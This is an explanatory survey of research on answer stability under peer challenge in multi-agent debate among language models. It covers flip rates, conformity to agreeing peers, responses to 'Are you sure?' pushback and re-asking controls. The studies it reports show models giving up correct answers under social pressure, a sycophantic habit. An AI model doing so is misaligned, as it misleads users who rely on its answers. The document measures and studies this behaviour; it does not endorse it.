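# Answer stability under peer challenge as evidence of correctness in language-model agents

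## What it means to test an answer by challenging it

Answer stability under peer challenge is a way to estimate whether a language model's answer is correct without knowing the correct answer. Several copies of a model, or several different models, answer the same question. When two disagree, one reads the other's answer, usually with the reasoning behind it, and answers again. An observer repeats this and counts how often the challenged model keeps its first answer. If models keep correct answers more often than wrong ones, a high count is evidence that the answer is correct.

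In this field, an agent is one running instance of a language model that gives an answer and can revise it. Two agents running the same model with the same settings can still answer differently, because a model normally draws each piece of its output at random from a probability distribution.

### One round of debate

These challenges take place within multi-agent debate, a procedure in which several agents answer a question, read each other's answers and reasoning, and answer again. Much later work builds on the version that Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, proposed. One of their arithmetic questions was 12 + 15 × 21 + 0 − 3 × 27, and the correct result is 246. Suppose agents A, B and C each work it out. Agent A gets 246. Agents B and C both take 3 × 27 to be 71 instead of 81, so both arrive at 256. (The question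 is real; the three answers are hypothetical.) A round of debate then runs like this:

1. Each agent answers alone and writes out its working.
2. The program that runs the debate copies the other agents' responses into each agent's context, meaning the text a model reads before it writes. Agent A's context now holds the question, its own working, and two derivations that end in 256.
3. An instruction asks for a new answer. For maths problems, Du and colleagues told each agent to use the other solutions "as additional information".
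4. All three agents answer again, and the new answers feed the next round if there is one. After the last round a majority vote usually settles the group's answer.

A peer challenge is one step in this procedure. Agent A, the receiver, reads an answer from agent B, the challenger, that differs from its own, and then answers again.

Du and colleagues used debate to improve answers. On arithmetic, a model from the ChatGPT family scored 67.0% alone, 69.0% with a majority vote among independent answers, and 81.8% after debate. Later comparisons have been less favorable to debate. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, ran several forms of debate on seven benchmarks and found that voting without any debate accounts for most of the gain. With one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, the vote averaged 76.9% and the best form of debate 73.8%. These results weaken the case for debate as a way to improve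 answers, but they don't settle whether it is useful as a test. Even if debate leaves average accuracy unchanged, the agents that keep their answers can be right more often than the agents that change them.

### Signs of reliability before any challenge

Someone who asks a model a real question has no answer key, as a benchmark would, and must still decide what to do with the reply. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists what a trustworthy estimate of correctness would allow: passing hard questions to a stronger model, declining to answer, asking a human to check, or spending more computation only where it is needed. Such estimates are still needed, even with better models. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked one flagship model from each of six laboratories questions about a folder of financial documents, most of them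 irrelevant to any given question. Accuracy ranged from 67.5% to 80.5% under a fairly lenient grader that looked for the expected answer inside the reply.

In the arithmetic example, the software has two candidate answers, 246 and 256, and must return one. Pre-debate signals, which estimate an answer's reliability before any challenge, take the least computation, and four are common.

- The lowest token log-likelihood. A model writes in tokens (words or fragments of words) and gives each one a probability. The logarithm of that probability is the token's log-likelihood, and the lowest value in a response marks the point where the model's choice was least certain.
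- Perplexity, which summarises the whole response. For $n$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ it equals $\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log p_i\right)$. Four tokens at 0.9 give a perplexity of 1.11; if one of them drops to 0.1, perplexity rises to 1.92, roughly the uncertainty of a coin toss at every token.
- Stated confidence: the prompt asks the model for a number, say from 0 to 100, along with its answer.
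- Agreement among repeated samples, or self-consistency. The same model answers the same question many times in separate contexts, and the share of samples that give the commonest answer is the score.

Token probabilities require no extra computation, but many commercial models do not expose them. Chen, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Self-signals Driven Multi-LLM Debate for Efficient and Accurate Reasoning*, used them to let an agent skip debate when its first answer looked certain enough. The signals have no settled ranking. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites some studies that favour stated confidence, others that favour token probability, and others that favour sample agreement.

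Each of these signals has some value. ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored the stated confidence of 15 models by its mean squared distance from the truth (the Brier score, where lower is better). Guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875. The best two models scored 0.103, but five of the 15 did worse than random guessing.

But all four signals measure how strongly a model favours an answer, and a model can strongly favour a wrong one. If agent B's model nearly always produces 71 for 3 × 27, the token probabilities will be high, the perplexity will be low, the stated confidence will probably be high, and nearly every repeated sample will be 256. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how often this happens with GPT-4.1, now an old model, on graduate-level science questions. In 77% of cases at least four-fifths of the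 50 samples agreed, and in 48% of those cases the majority answer was wrong.

Longer reasoning may make the problem worse. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, keeping the weights the same. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match in all ten comparisons; for the larger model on a set of 500 maths problems, the chance rose from 0.30 to 0.49. The models were also wrong less often, and the two effects roughly cancelled in overall accuracy. But repetition became a less reliable guide to the errors that remained. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a high log-probability for the answer was associated with correct answers when reasoning was off and with errors when it was on.

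The most direct evidence on debating agents comes from Jiang, Shahout and colleagues (2026), in *SVR-MAD*. They ran six agents on each of several olympiad-level maths questions and ranked the agents by lowest token log-likelihood, by perplexity and by stated confidence, but not by agreement among repeated samples. When at least four of the six agents had the correct answer before debate, the top-ranked agent was right 67–87% of the time. When only one had it, the top-ranked agent was right 5–34% of the time. Part of this drop is expected, because an agent picked at random would be right at least 67% of the time in the first case and 17% in the second. When only one agent was correct, the weakest signal did worse than a random pick and the strongest did about twice as well.

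### Resistance to persuasion as evidence

Unlike these signals, a challenge presents the agent with an opposing argument. Agent A reads agent B's working, multiplies 3 by 27 again, gets 81, and has a reason to keep its answer of 246. When agent B reads agent A's working, the same check exposes B's mistake and gives it a reason to switch. The central idea is that an agent with sound reasoning should be harder to talk out of its answer.

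In work on language-model debate, the idea of testing an answer by challenging it goes back to a remark by Du and colleagues in 2023. They had asked agents for facts about well-known computer scientists. The agents reported high confidence in every answer when asked, so these reports were of little use. But when many instances of the model had all given the same fact, it was very hard to make any of them change it, whereas instances that differed changed their answers quickly. Du and colleagues suggested that "ease of persuasion" might be a way to assess factual confidence. They gave no measurements for this suggestion, and it concerned confidence rather than correctness.

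Also in May 2023, Wang, Yue and Sun (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?*, started from a similar premise, that "true understanding withstands challenges". They took questions ChatGPT had answered correctly and had a second copy, playing a user with a wrong solution, argue against it. Depending on the benchmark, ChatGPT ended up agreeing to a wrong answer in 22% to over 70% of cases. This doesn't refute the idea that stability is evidence of correctness, because they challenged only correct answers. If wrong answers are abandoned even more often, keeping an answer under challenge is still evidence that it is correct.

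In May 2026, Jiang and colleagues quantified the idea with a survival rate, which is the number of times an agent keeps its answer minus the number of times it changes it, divided by the number of debates. They describe the pre-debate signals as a prior estimate and the outcomes of challenges as evidence that should override it. They concede that an agent may keep a wrong answer because the opposing argument was poor or because the model is overconfident.

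The theory of debate that Choi and colleagues propose gives a deeper reason for doubt. In their model, each agent has a weight for every possible answer and picks answers in proportion to the weights. When an agent reads its peers' responses, it adds one to an answer's weight for each peer that gave it. On these assumptions, the expected belief in the correct answer stays the same from round to round. The quality of an argument has no effect. If real agents worked this way, whether agent A kept 246 would depend only on 246's initial weight and how many peers opposed it, and anyone could estimate the initial weight with less computation by sampling the language model repeatedly. The case for challenging an answer therefore depends on agents checking the reasoning they read, at least some of the time.

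### Stability, agreement and consistency

The stability of one agent's answer under challenge is different from agreement within a group or consistency across repeated samples, though the three are easily confused. In the arithmetic example, the group favours 256, the wrong answer, by two to one. Repeated sampling, with no peer involved, might show agent A's model giving 246 nine times in ten. Neither the vote nor the samples show whether agent A stays at 246 after reading agent B's working.

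In practice, a model's answer can be consistent across samples but unstable under challenge. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, collected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 samples. After they added interfering material to the context, accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. The interference they studied included misleading documents and peers who agreed on a wrong answer. A single interfering item caused far smaller losses, typically 11 to 29 points. Wang and colleagues had found a similar effect on grade-school maths, where ChatGPT gave up the correct answer in 35.1% of cases even when all nine of its samples were right. These results also qualify the remark by Du and colleagues, since an answer that a model repeats every time is evidently not always hard to dislodge.

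Agreement within a group is even less like stability, because a divided group can become unanimous only if someone changes an answer. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), debate increased the share of questions on which all three agents settled on the same wrong answer. After twelve rounds, the three debating agents provided about as much independent information as 1.02 to 1.07 separate voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for agents that only reflected on their own answers. If only agent A has the correct answer and agents B and C persuade it to switch to 256, all three agree on a wrong answer.

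Agents also keep their answers on questions that have no correct answer. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had current models debate opinion questions about politics and society, and found that members chose the same option at the end as at the start in 92.2–96.6% of cases. Correctness can't explain this stability, so a high rate of kept answers is little evidence of correctness until we know how the same agents behave when they are wrong.

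### The four outcomes of a challenge

The receiver's first answer is either correct or wrong, and after the challenge the receiver either keeps it or abandons it.

| First answer | Kept | Abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Agent A stays at 246 | Agent A gives up 246 |
| Wrong | Agent B stays at 256 | Agent B gives up 256, for 246 or for another wrong number |

Papers use different names for some of these cells. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) calls the share of correct answers lost after exposure to peers the vulnerability rate, and the share of wrong answers corrected the recovery rate. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) separates unsupported yielding, where a model drops a correct answer under pushback that contains no new information, from rational updating, where it corrects a wrong answer after seeing relevant evidence. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy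 of LLM Sycophancy*, object to any single flip rate that counts corrections and capitulations alike. From here on, "flip rate" means the share of initially correct answers that change, which avoids this problem.

The bottom right cell needs the most care, because an agent that abandons a wrong answer may adopt another wrong one. Du and colleagues illustrate debate with a puzzle about a treasure chest that holds 595 gems. One agent first answers 225, changes to 560 after reading the correct solution, and reaches 595 only a round later. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) examines 487 cases in which an agent kept its answer after self-reflection and after seeing its peers' answers alone, then adopted a peer's answer once it saw the full reasoning. Of these, 166 went from correct to wrong, 146 from wrong to correct, and 175 from one wrong answer to another, so agents that abandoned a wrong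 answer adopted the right one less than half the time.

*HCP-MAD* (2026) reports how answers changed over whole debates under a standard procedure on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. In 66.8% of cases a correct answer stayed correct, and in 14.9% it became wrong. In 6.1% a wrong answer became correct, and in 12.2% it stayed wrong. Debate made more than twice as many answers wrong as it corrected, but there were also more than four times as many correct answers as wrong ones at the start. The 12.2% may include switches from one wrong answer to another, so it doesn't show how often agents kept the same wrong answer.

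An observer needs an answer key to fill in all four cells. Without one, the observer can tell that agent A kept 246 and agent B gave up 256, but not which row either agent belongs in. How strongly a kept answer suggests correctness depends on how much more often agents keep correct answers than wrong ones. Researchers have to measure this beforehand, on questions with known answers.

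## Setting up the challenge

The keep rate is the share of challenges after which the receiver gives the same answer as before. It is easy to count but sensitive to the details of the challenge. Replacing one peer with four, or presenting the opposing answer as the view of an expert panel, can lower it by more than ten percentage points even when the question, the model and the opposing answer stay the same. Keep rates from different experiments are therefore hard to compare unless the researchers set up the challenge in the same way.

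### Who challenges

In an ordinary debate, the challenger is another agent that reached a different answer on its own. Jiang and colleagues use such challengers, choosing only peers that disagree with the receiver and preferring those that look most reliable. The method needs no answer key, so it works on questions whose answer nobody knows yet, but it doesn't control the strength of the challenge. Agent B's case for 256 contains a slip that is easy to find, but a different challenger might make a subtler mistake or might be right. A receiver that faces weak challengers will probably keep more answers than an equally good receiver that faces strong ones.

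The alternative is to have a model write arguments for chosen wrong answers, which lets researchers control what each receiver reads. This does need an answer key, so it suits calibration better than everyday use. Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, tested seven models this way on 2,052 MMLU questions, spread evenly over 57 subjects. Their protocol has two stages:

1. In a separate session, a model receives a question and one of its wrong options, and writes an argument of one, three, five or ten sentences for that option. The prompt tells it to rebut every other option and bans hedging words such as "however". If the model refuses, the item drops out.
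2. In a fresh session, the receiver answers the question normally. If it is right, the next message presents the argument as reasoning that supports another choice, and asks for the correct answer again.

The message never mentions that anyone disagrees, because Nikeghbal and colleagues wanted to measure the effect of the argument without social pressure. They measure the flip rate. Every first answer they count is correct, so the keep rate is one minus the flip rate.

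The table gives their flip rates in percent. The first two columns of figures are averages over the four argument lengths, and the other three cover only ten-sentence arguments.

| Receiver | Own argument, unattributed | Own argument, attributed to the receiver | Own argument, ten sentences | Other models' arguments | Most effective argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3 | 97.8 | 96.8 | 99.0 | 99.9 |
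| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.8 | 80.4 | 79.3 | 83.3 | 94.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.3 | 83.0 | 71.9 | 61.7 | 84.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.3 | 54.3 | 45.8 | 48.8 | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4 | 30.4 | 21.3 | 15.5 | 23.6 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 23.0 | 24.0 | 20.7 | 18.1 | 31.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.5 | 20.3 | 15.7 | 13.6 | 28.1 |

Flip rates ranged from 17.5% to 97.3%. Model size explains some of the variation within the Qwen family, but Llama-3.3-70B flipped nearly twice as often as the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. The rate also varied by subject, averaging 20.9% across models for elementary mathematics and 80.8% for moral disputes.

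Nikeghbal and colleagues also had every model challenge every other. The challenged model accounted for 76.7% of the variance in flip rates, the model that wrote the argument for 12.0%, and the subject for 9.3%. Because keep rates depend mostly on the model being challenged, raw rates from different models shouldn't be compared directly. For example, keeping 80% of correct answers would be ordinary for Qwen3.5-35B but very unusual for Llama-3.3-70B.

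The quality of the argument still matters for some receivers. When Nikeghbal and colleagues picked, for each question, the argument that had flipped the most models, the flip rate of Qwen3.5-9B rose from 45.8% to 69.4%. Part of this rise comes from the selection method, since they chose the arguments by their effect on the same seven models. GPT-5.1 wrote 24.4% of the chosen arguments and Llama-3.1-8B wrote 3.7%, so the models that were hard to flip also tended to be the better challengers.

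I would not carry these rates over to other settings.

Nikeghbal and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning modes and set the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to 0. Current models usually reason before they answer, and reasoning tends to make them harder to mislead. The final question, "Given this new reasoning, what is then the correct answer?", arguably encourages models to change their answers. Because the researchers challenged only correct answers, their results cover only two of the four outcomes.

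The choice of challenger also determines which answer the receiver has to resist. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, had six current models fill the blank in each of ten sentences 100 times. They then offered each model pairs of words and told it that other participants had all chosen the one it favoured less. With ten participants, that word's share of the choices rose by an average of 49 percentage points if the model had sometimes written it unprompted. The share did not rise if the word's meaning was far from the model's usual choice. The sentences have no single correct answer, so the result concerns influence, not accuracy. But it matters for debates among copies of one model, because the opposing answer is always one that the model itself sometimes produces.

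### One peer or several

In the debates of Du and colleagues, each agent reads all its peers' responses at once. Jiang and colleagues run separate debates between the agent being challenged and one challenger at a time. Showing all the responses together is closer to how most debate systems work, but it makes the effect of the arguments' strength hard to separate from the effect of the number of peers making them.

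The number of peers who agree on a wrong answer has a large effect. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, gave 23 open-weight models scripted messages from peers who asserted a wrong answer. On MMLU, the models abandoned 11.2% of their correct answers when challenged by one such peer and 22.8% when challenged by four who agreed. Going from one peer to four raised the share from 36.5% to 54.8% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and from 42.5% to 71.0% on SimpleQA, which tests recall of facts without answer options. With a single correct dissenter in the group, the SimpleQA figure fell to 54.9%.

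The effect of adding participants levels off. For words that the models sometimes wrote unprompted, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou measured a shift of 22 points with one participant. The shift rose to 49 points with more participants, but nearly all of that increase had occurred by five.

Some of this pressure may come from repetition. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, compared several named speakers, each asserting the same wrong answer once, with one unattributed line repeated the same number of times. In two small models, a single unattributed line overturned 91.6% of correct answers, while a single named speaker overturned 51.3%. With six repetitions or six speakers, the figures were 74.7% and 62.7%. A receiver that gives way to five agreeing peers may therefore be reacting to the repeated sentence rather than to the number of opinions behind it.

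One-to-one challenges make a test of correctness easier to interpret, because each outcome can be traced to one opposing message. Hussain and Nielbo's results suggest that even one wrong peer is enough to separate stable answers from unstable ones. Four peers overturned 14.7% of the correct MMLU answers that had withstood a single peer and 73.4% of those that had not. Hussain and Nielbo suspect that many of the unstable answers were lucky guesses.

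### Answer, reasoning or bare doubt

A challenger's message can contain its answer, its reasoning or both. *Who Convinced Whom?* separates their effects in three open-weight models of roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters. The experiment took real debates in which a peer disagreed with the receiver, and edited the peer's response to leave only its final-answer line or only its reasoning. The outcome was a change in probabilities instead of a count of flips. If the receiver first answered $X$ and the peer answered $Y$, the adoption margin is

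$$m = \log p(Y) - \log p(X),$$

so a rise of 1 multiplies the odds of $Y$ over $X$ by about 2.7.

On Qwen3.5-9B, the answer alone raised the margin by 0.59 and the reasoning alone by 1.31, multiplying the odds by about 1.8 and 3.7. The full response raised it by 1.95. Reasoning accounted for 69% of the two separate effects combined, and for 60% on Gemma-4-E4B. These shares are rough because the separate effects added up to less than the effect of the full response on Llama-3.1-8B, and to more on Gemma. Removing the final-answer line also doesn't completely hide the answer, since a derivation that arrives at 256 usually reveals that the answer is 256.

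Shorter reasons have less effect. When Hussain and Nielbo's four peers added a brief rationale, the share of correct answers they overturned rose by 2.1 points on MMLU, 0.1 on GPQA and 3.2 on SimpleQA. Expressing great certainty lowered the share by 4.2, 6.6 and 12.7 points. Similarly, among the longer arguments tested by Nikeghbal and colleagues, those that failed to flip the receiver used more confident wording than those that succeeded. Lengthening the arguments from one sentence to ten hardly changed the average flip rate (48.4% against 50.2%), though it added about ten points for the two smaller Qwen models.

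The full response is the better default for a challenge message, because the case for challenging answers depends on agents checking each other's work. If agent B makes a mistake multiplying 3 by 27, agent A can find it only if the message includes that line. An answer-only message uses fewer tokens and is easy to keep constant across challengers, but it leaves the receiver with only its own work to check.

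A challenge can express doubt without offering an opposing answer. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, asked four models 200 reasoning and maths questions from LiveBench, a benchmark designed to keep its questions out of training data. They then replied either "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!", regardless of the answer. The table counts the changes that followed.

| Model | Correct at first | "Are you sure?": right to wrong | "Are you sure?": wrong to right | "You are wrong!": right to wrong | "You are wrong!": wrong to right |
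|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 | 7 | 14 | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 | 6 | 30 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 | 10 | 93 | 11 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 73 | 6 | 12 | 14 | 18 |

GPT-5.2 gave up 54% of its correct answers after "Are you sure?" and 23% after "You are wrong!", while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up 7% and 71%. The two models had almost the same accuracy, so this reversal is hard to explain by how well they understood the questions. Saadat and Nemzer attribute it to learned conversational habits. Newer models have replaced all four models tested and may react differently.

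Keep rates under bare doubt are a poor substitute for keep rates under peer challenge, because bare doubt is not simply a milder form of an argued challenge. GPT-5.1, the predecessor of GPT-5.2, gave up 23.4% of its correct answers when it read an argument for a specific wrong option. The comparison with GPT-5.2 under bare doubt is loose because the questions were different, but a receiver can evidently be steadier against an argument than against a question with no content.

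### How the prompt describes the source

The same message can be attributed to "another agent", an expert, a model of the same family or nobody in particular. Hu and Qu tested six open-weight models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, varying only this description. The description mattered, but most of the challenge's effect remained without any speaker. Six unattributed lines asserting a wrong answer overturned 66.5% of correct answers, compared with 10.3% for a request to double-check. Labelling the lines "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on lowered the figure to 57.4%, and attributing them to a panel of expert professors raised it to 79.4%.

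A peer's stated track record influences models more than the peer's credentials do. In a second experiment, *Who Convinced Whom?* introduced the peer as either a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown record on similar questions. Changing the status moved the adoption margin by 0.08 on Qwen, 0.01 on Llama and 0.79 on Gemma. Changing the record from poor to strong moved it by 0.56, 0.88 and 1.91, respectively. In all three models, a professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description.

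Receivers also favour text that the prompt presents as their own. The same paper reports that swapping the labels on the receiver's previous response and a peer's response, without changing their wording, moved the margin by 0.75 to 1.30 towards the text now labelled as the receiver's own. Moving that text elsewhere in the prompt changed the margin by about 0.03 at most. Nikeghbal and colleagues found the same tendency in flip rates when they added a note saying that the receiver had written the opposing argument in an earlier session. Every model's flip rate rose, by 7.1 points on average and by 18.7 for Qwen3.5-4B. A debate program that is unclear about which agent wrote what can therefore change the keep rate by accident.

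Group labels, even arbitrary ones, affect how often a model adopts its peers' answer. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open-weight models a wrong answer that seven peers agreed on. The models adopted it in 13.3% of cases when the peers had no group label, 16.7% when the peers belonged to the model's own group and 7.6% when they belonged to another. When the groups were called "Blue" and "Green", the rate for peers from the other group was 4.2%. Asking the models to reason step by step halved the rate for unlabelled peers to 6.7% and removed most of the difference between groups. This is one reason to expect models that reason to have lower flip rates than those in *Who Flips?*.

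*More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) reports that hiding the agents' identities changed debate accuracy by at most one or two points on three datasets. This may be consistent with these results, because accuracy can stay level while the keep rate changes if the additional switches from right to wrong answers cancel those from wrong to right.

The safest choice is to describe the challenger in the same plain words in every challenge, such as "another agent". If a challenger has a strong record, mentioning it gives the receiver useful information, but the keep rate then reflects the influence of the record as well as the strength of the argument. Anyone who later weights agents by their records would then count the same information twice.

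### When an answer counts as kept

An answer counts as kept if the second answer matches the first, whether or not either is correct. Some scoring schemes don't record matches. Saadat and Nemzer, for example, marked each answer right or wrong, so their data give a keep rate only for correct answers. The data show that 61 of GPT-5.2's 67 wrong answers were still wrong after "Are you sure?", but not how many of those 61 were unchanged.

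A conformity rate usually counts only moves to the peers' answer, so it misses other changes. Hussain and Nielbo tracked these separately and found that the receiver gave a third answer or declined to answer in 2–9% of cases, depending on the condition. The keep rate is therefore somewhat lower than 100% minus the conformity rate.

How to compare the two answers depends on their format:

- For multiple choice, matching the option letter is enough, provided that the options stay in the same order. If the program shuffles them between the two answers, it has to compare the text of the options.
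- For numbers and formulas, the program should first convert both answers to a common form, so that 246 and 246.0 match, as do 1/2 and 0.5.
- For free text, a person or another model has to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. Saadat and Nemzer marked answers by hand without knowing which model had written them, which is practical for a few hundred questions. Hussain and Nielbo used a Llama model to grade SimpleQA. It agreed with a simple text-matching check on 98.6% of the responses that allowed one, but they did not compare it with human graders.

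When answers are free text, the judge has to compare the receiver's answers with each other, because checking them only against the key doesn't show whether two wrong answers are the same. Jiang and colleagues avoided this problem by using only questions whose answers a program can compare, and they list open-ended tasks as a limitation.

*Who Convinced Whom?* used a limit of 2,048 tokens because, at 512, 28–50% of Qwen3.5-9B's responses broke off before the final answer. Even with the higher limit, some responses had no readable answer, most often in the first round. Counting an unreadable second answer as a change would make a long-winded agent look unstable, so it is better to leave out challenges where the answer before or after the challenge is unreadable, and report how many there were.

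### What to report with a keep rate

To make a keep rate interpretable, a report should state:

- the receiver's model, its temperature and whether it reasoned before answering;
- the questions, and separate keep rates for correct and wrong first answers;
- who wrote the opposing message, and whether its author had reached that answer independently or argued for an assigned one;
- how many peers the receiver read at once, and how many of them agreed;
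- the exact wording of the challenge, including any description of the source;
- the rule for matching answers, with counts of third answers, refusals and unreadable responses;
- how often the same receiver keeps its answer when asked again without any peer's message.

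## Separating the effect of a challenge from the effect of asking again

A raw keep rate mixes the effect of the peer's message with two tendencies that models show even without a peer. Models sometimes change their answer when asked the same question twice. If agent B drops 256 after reading agent A's working, the working may have persuaded it, or B may have multiplied 3 by 27 again and happened to get 81 this time. Models also tend to repeat what they have already said. Agent A may stay at 246 because it found the slip in B's working, or because it has already given that answer. Instability lowers the keep rate and commitment raises it, so the rate can look unremarkable even when both are strong.

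### The re-asking control

A re-asking control measures the instability by having the receiver start from the same first answer and answer again without any peer's message. Suppose receivers keep 80% of their answers under challenge and 85% when re-asked. Of every 100 answers, 20 change after the challenge, but about 15 would have changed anyway, so the peer accounts for about 5 percentage points of the change. Attributing all 20 changes to the peer would overstate its influence fourfold.

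Establishing a difference this small takes many trials. With 100 questions in each condition, the standard error of the difference is about 5.4 percentage points, which is larger than the difference. About 460 questions per condition would reduce the standard error to 2.5 points. Using the same questions and the same first answers in both conditions usually reduces it too, because hard questions then affect both rates alike.

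*Not All Flips Are Conformity* tested five GPT-4o agents on 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. On the roughly one in five questions where the agents disagreed, each answered again under three separate conditions. Agents changed 37.0% of their answers with no peer information, 46.9% when they saw their peers' answers, and 50.6% when they also saw their peers' reasoning. Re-asking alone therefore produced nearly three-quarters as much change as re-asking with peers' answers and reasoning. The 37% is probably high for current systems on ordinary questions, because GPT-4o is an old model and questions on which its copies disagree are bound to be less stable than average.

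The difference between the two rates is a net effect, because seeing peers' answers can cause some changes and prevent others. In the GPT-4o data, 2,436 of 5,200 answers changed when agents saw their peers' answers and 1,923 changed when they saw nothing, a difference of 513. But 1,094 answers changed only in the run with peers, and 581 changed only in the control. Some of this mismatch is noise. When GPT-4o answered 198 GPQA questions three times each with identical prompts, 22.4% of the pairs of answers to the same question disagreed, even at a temperature of 0. A single control answer is therefore a poor measure of stability. Repeating both runs several times and comparing the keep rates for each question is better.

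The control also has to use the same model and nearly the same wording as the challenge. On MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers when re-asked, while Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. Qwen3-Plus changed only 47.8% when shown its peers' answers, so subtracting its re-asking rate gives a negative peer effect. The peers' answers may have narrowed the range of answers it was likely to give. Wording also made a difference on GPQA, where GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. If the challenge used "reconsider" and the control used "answer again", about 8 points of the apparent peer effect would come from the difference in wording.

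When an agent keeps its answer after being asked again, that is weak evidence that the answer is correct. The GPT-4o counts imply that agents kept 76% of their correct answers and 55% of their wrong ones when re-asked with no peer involved. Some of the evidence that a challenge seems to provide may therefore come from asking again. Over all 4,900 questions, the majority vote was right 77.35% of the time after either re-asking or full debate, but debate used 57% more tokens.

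Jiang and colleagues' survival rate counts kept and changed answers without subtracting the changes that would occur if the question were asked again without a challenge. This would matter little for ranking agents that run the same model on the same question if their answers were equally unstable. But if wrong answers change more often on re-asking, as they did for GPT-4o, part of the difference in survival rate between right and wrong answers would appear without any challenger.

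### Extra text as a separate cause

A challenge also makes the prompt longer, and a plain re-asking control doesn't reproduce this. *The Cost of Consensus* adds a run that does. Teams of ten agents, all copies of one small open-weight model, worked through three rounds under one of three conditions:

- In debate, each agent read the reasoning and answers of its nine peers.
- In self-correction, each agent received the same revision prompt and its own previous answer, with no peer responses.
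- In the unrelated-reasoning condition, each agent read reasoning that peers had written for other problems.

The table shows the percentage accuracy of each team's final vote and of a single agent answering once. GSM-Hard consists of school maths problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard covers five difficult MMLU subjects.

| Questions | Model | One agent, one answer | Self-correction | Unrelated reasoning | Debate |
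|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6 | 61.0 | 63.2 | 58.8 |
| GSM-Hard | Ministral-3-8B | 24.7 | 48.3 | 31.3 | 20.7 |
| GSM-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 41.0 | 40.3 | 39.3 |
| MMLU-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 66.7 | 65.0 | 60.7 |
| MMLU-Hard | Ministral-3-8B | 53.7 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 62.0 |
| MMLU-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0 | 47.7 | 43.7 | 45.0 |

In the first row, accuracy more than doubled with debate, but self-correction did slightly better without any communication. Without the controls, the gain would have looked like an effect of debate. Debate was not the most accurate condition in any row, although the differences between debate and self-correction for Llama are small enough to be due to chance.

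On GSM-Hard, Ministral's accuracy was 27.6 points lower in debate than in self-correction. In the unrelated-reasoning run, where the agents read reasoning about other problems, it was already 17 points lower. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from the longer, more cluttered context rather than from persuasive wrong arguments. This split is approximate because the unrelated reasoning was coherent and could have helped the agents with arithmetic or formatting, as it may have done for Qwen. Still, Ministral's agents gave up 70% of their correct answers in debate on these problems, and many of those losses must have had little to do with persuasion.

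Accuracy is an insensitive measure of peer effects, because peers can change many answers without changing the score. On GSM-Hard, the share of Llama agents that gave their team's most common answer was 46.5% under self-correction and 67.6% under debate, while accuracy hardly changed. To measure how a challenge affects keep rates, researchers should also count kept answers in the control runs.

### When the agent settles on its new answer

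*Who Convinced Whom?* extends the re-asking control to whole debates. In every round of its matched reflection condition, each of three agents receives the same message as in the debate, but without the other agents' responses. The questions and the number of rounds are the same, so any difference between the two conditions comes from the peers' responses and not from extra chances to think.

This control shows that late rounds can inflate a keep rate. In twelve-round runs with Llama-3.1-8B, no agent changed its answer after the first round of revision in 70% of debating groups, compared with 14% of groups that only reflected. The figures were 90% and 80% for Qwen3.5-9B, and 88% and 67% for Gemma-4-E4B. Agents in a debate quickly agree, and then keep their answers because nobody opposes them. A keep rate should therefore count only cases where the receiver read an answer different from its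 own.

The same experiments include a test of when an agent settles on a changed answer. For each response in which an agent switched, the researchers did the following:

1. They restored the context as it stood just after the agent had read the round's message, before it had written any reasoning.
2. They appended the phrase that introduces a final answer, which forced the model to choose at once.
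3. They read off the most probable option and checked whether it matched the answer that the agent went on to give.

On Qwen3.5-9B, the forced choice already matched the eventual answer in 65.4% of the changes made in debate, compared with 22.3% of those made in reflection. The corresponding rates were 52.4% and 35.4% on Llama, and 48.5% and 12.6% on Gemma. So in many debate turns, the receiver's written reasoning comes after the switch. If agent B writes that it has rechecked 3 × 27 and now accepts 246, it may have already switched to 246 before rechecking anything.

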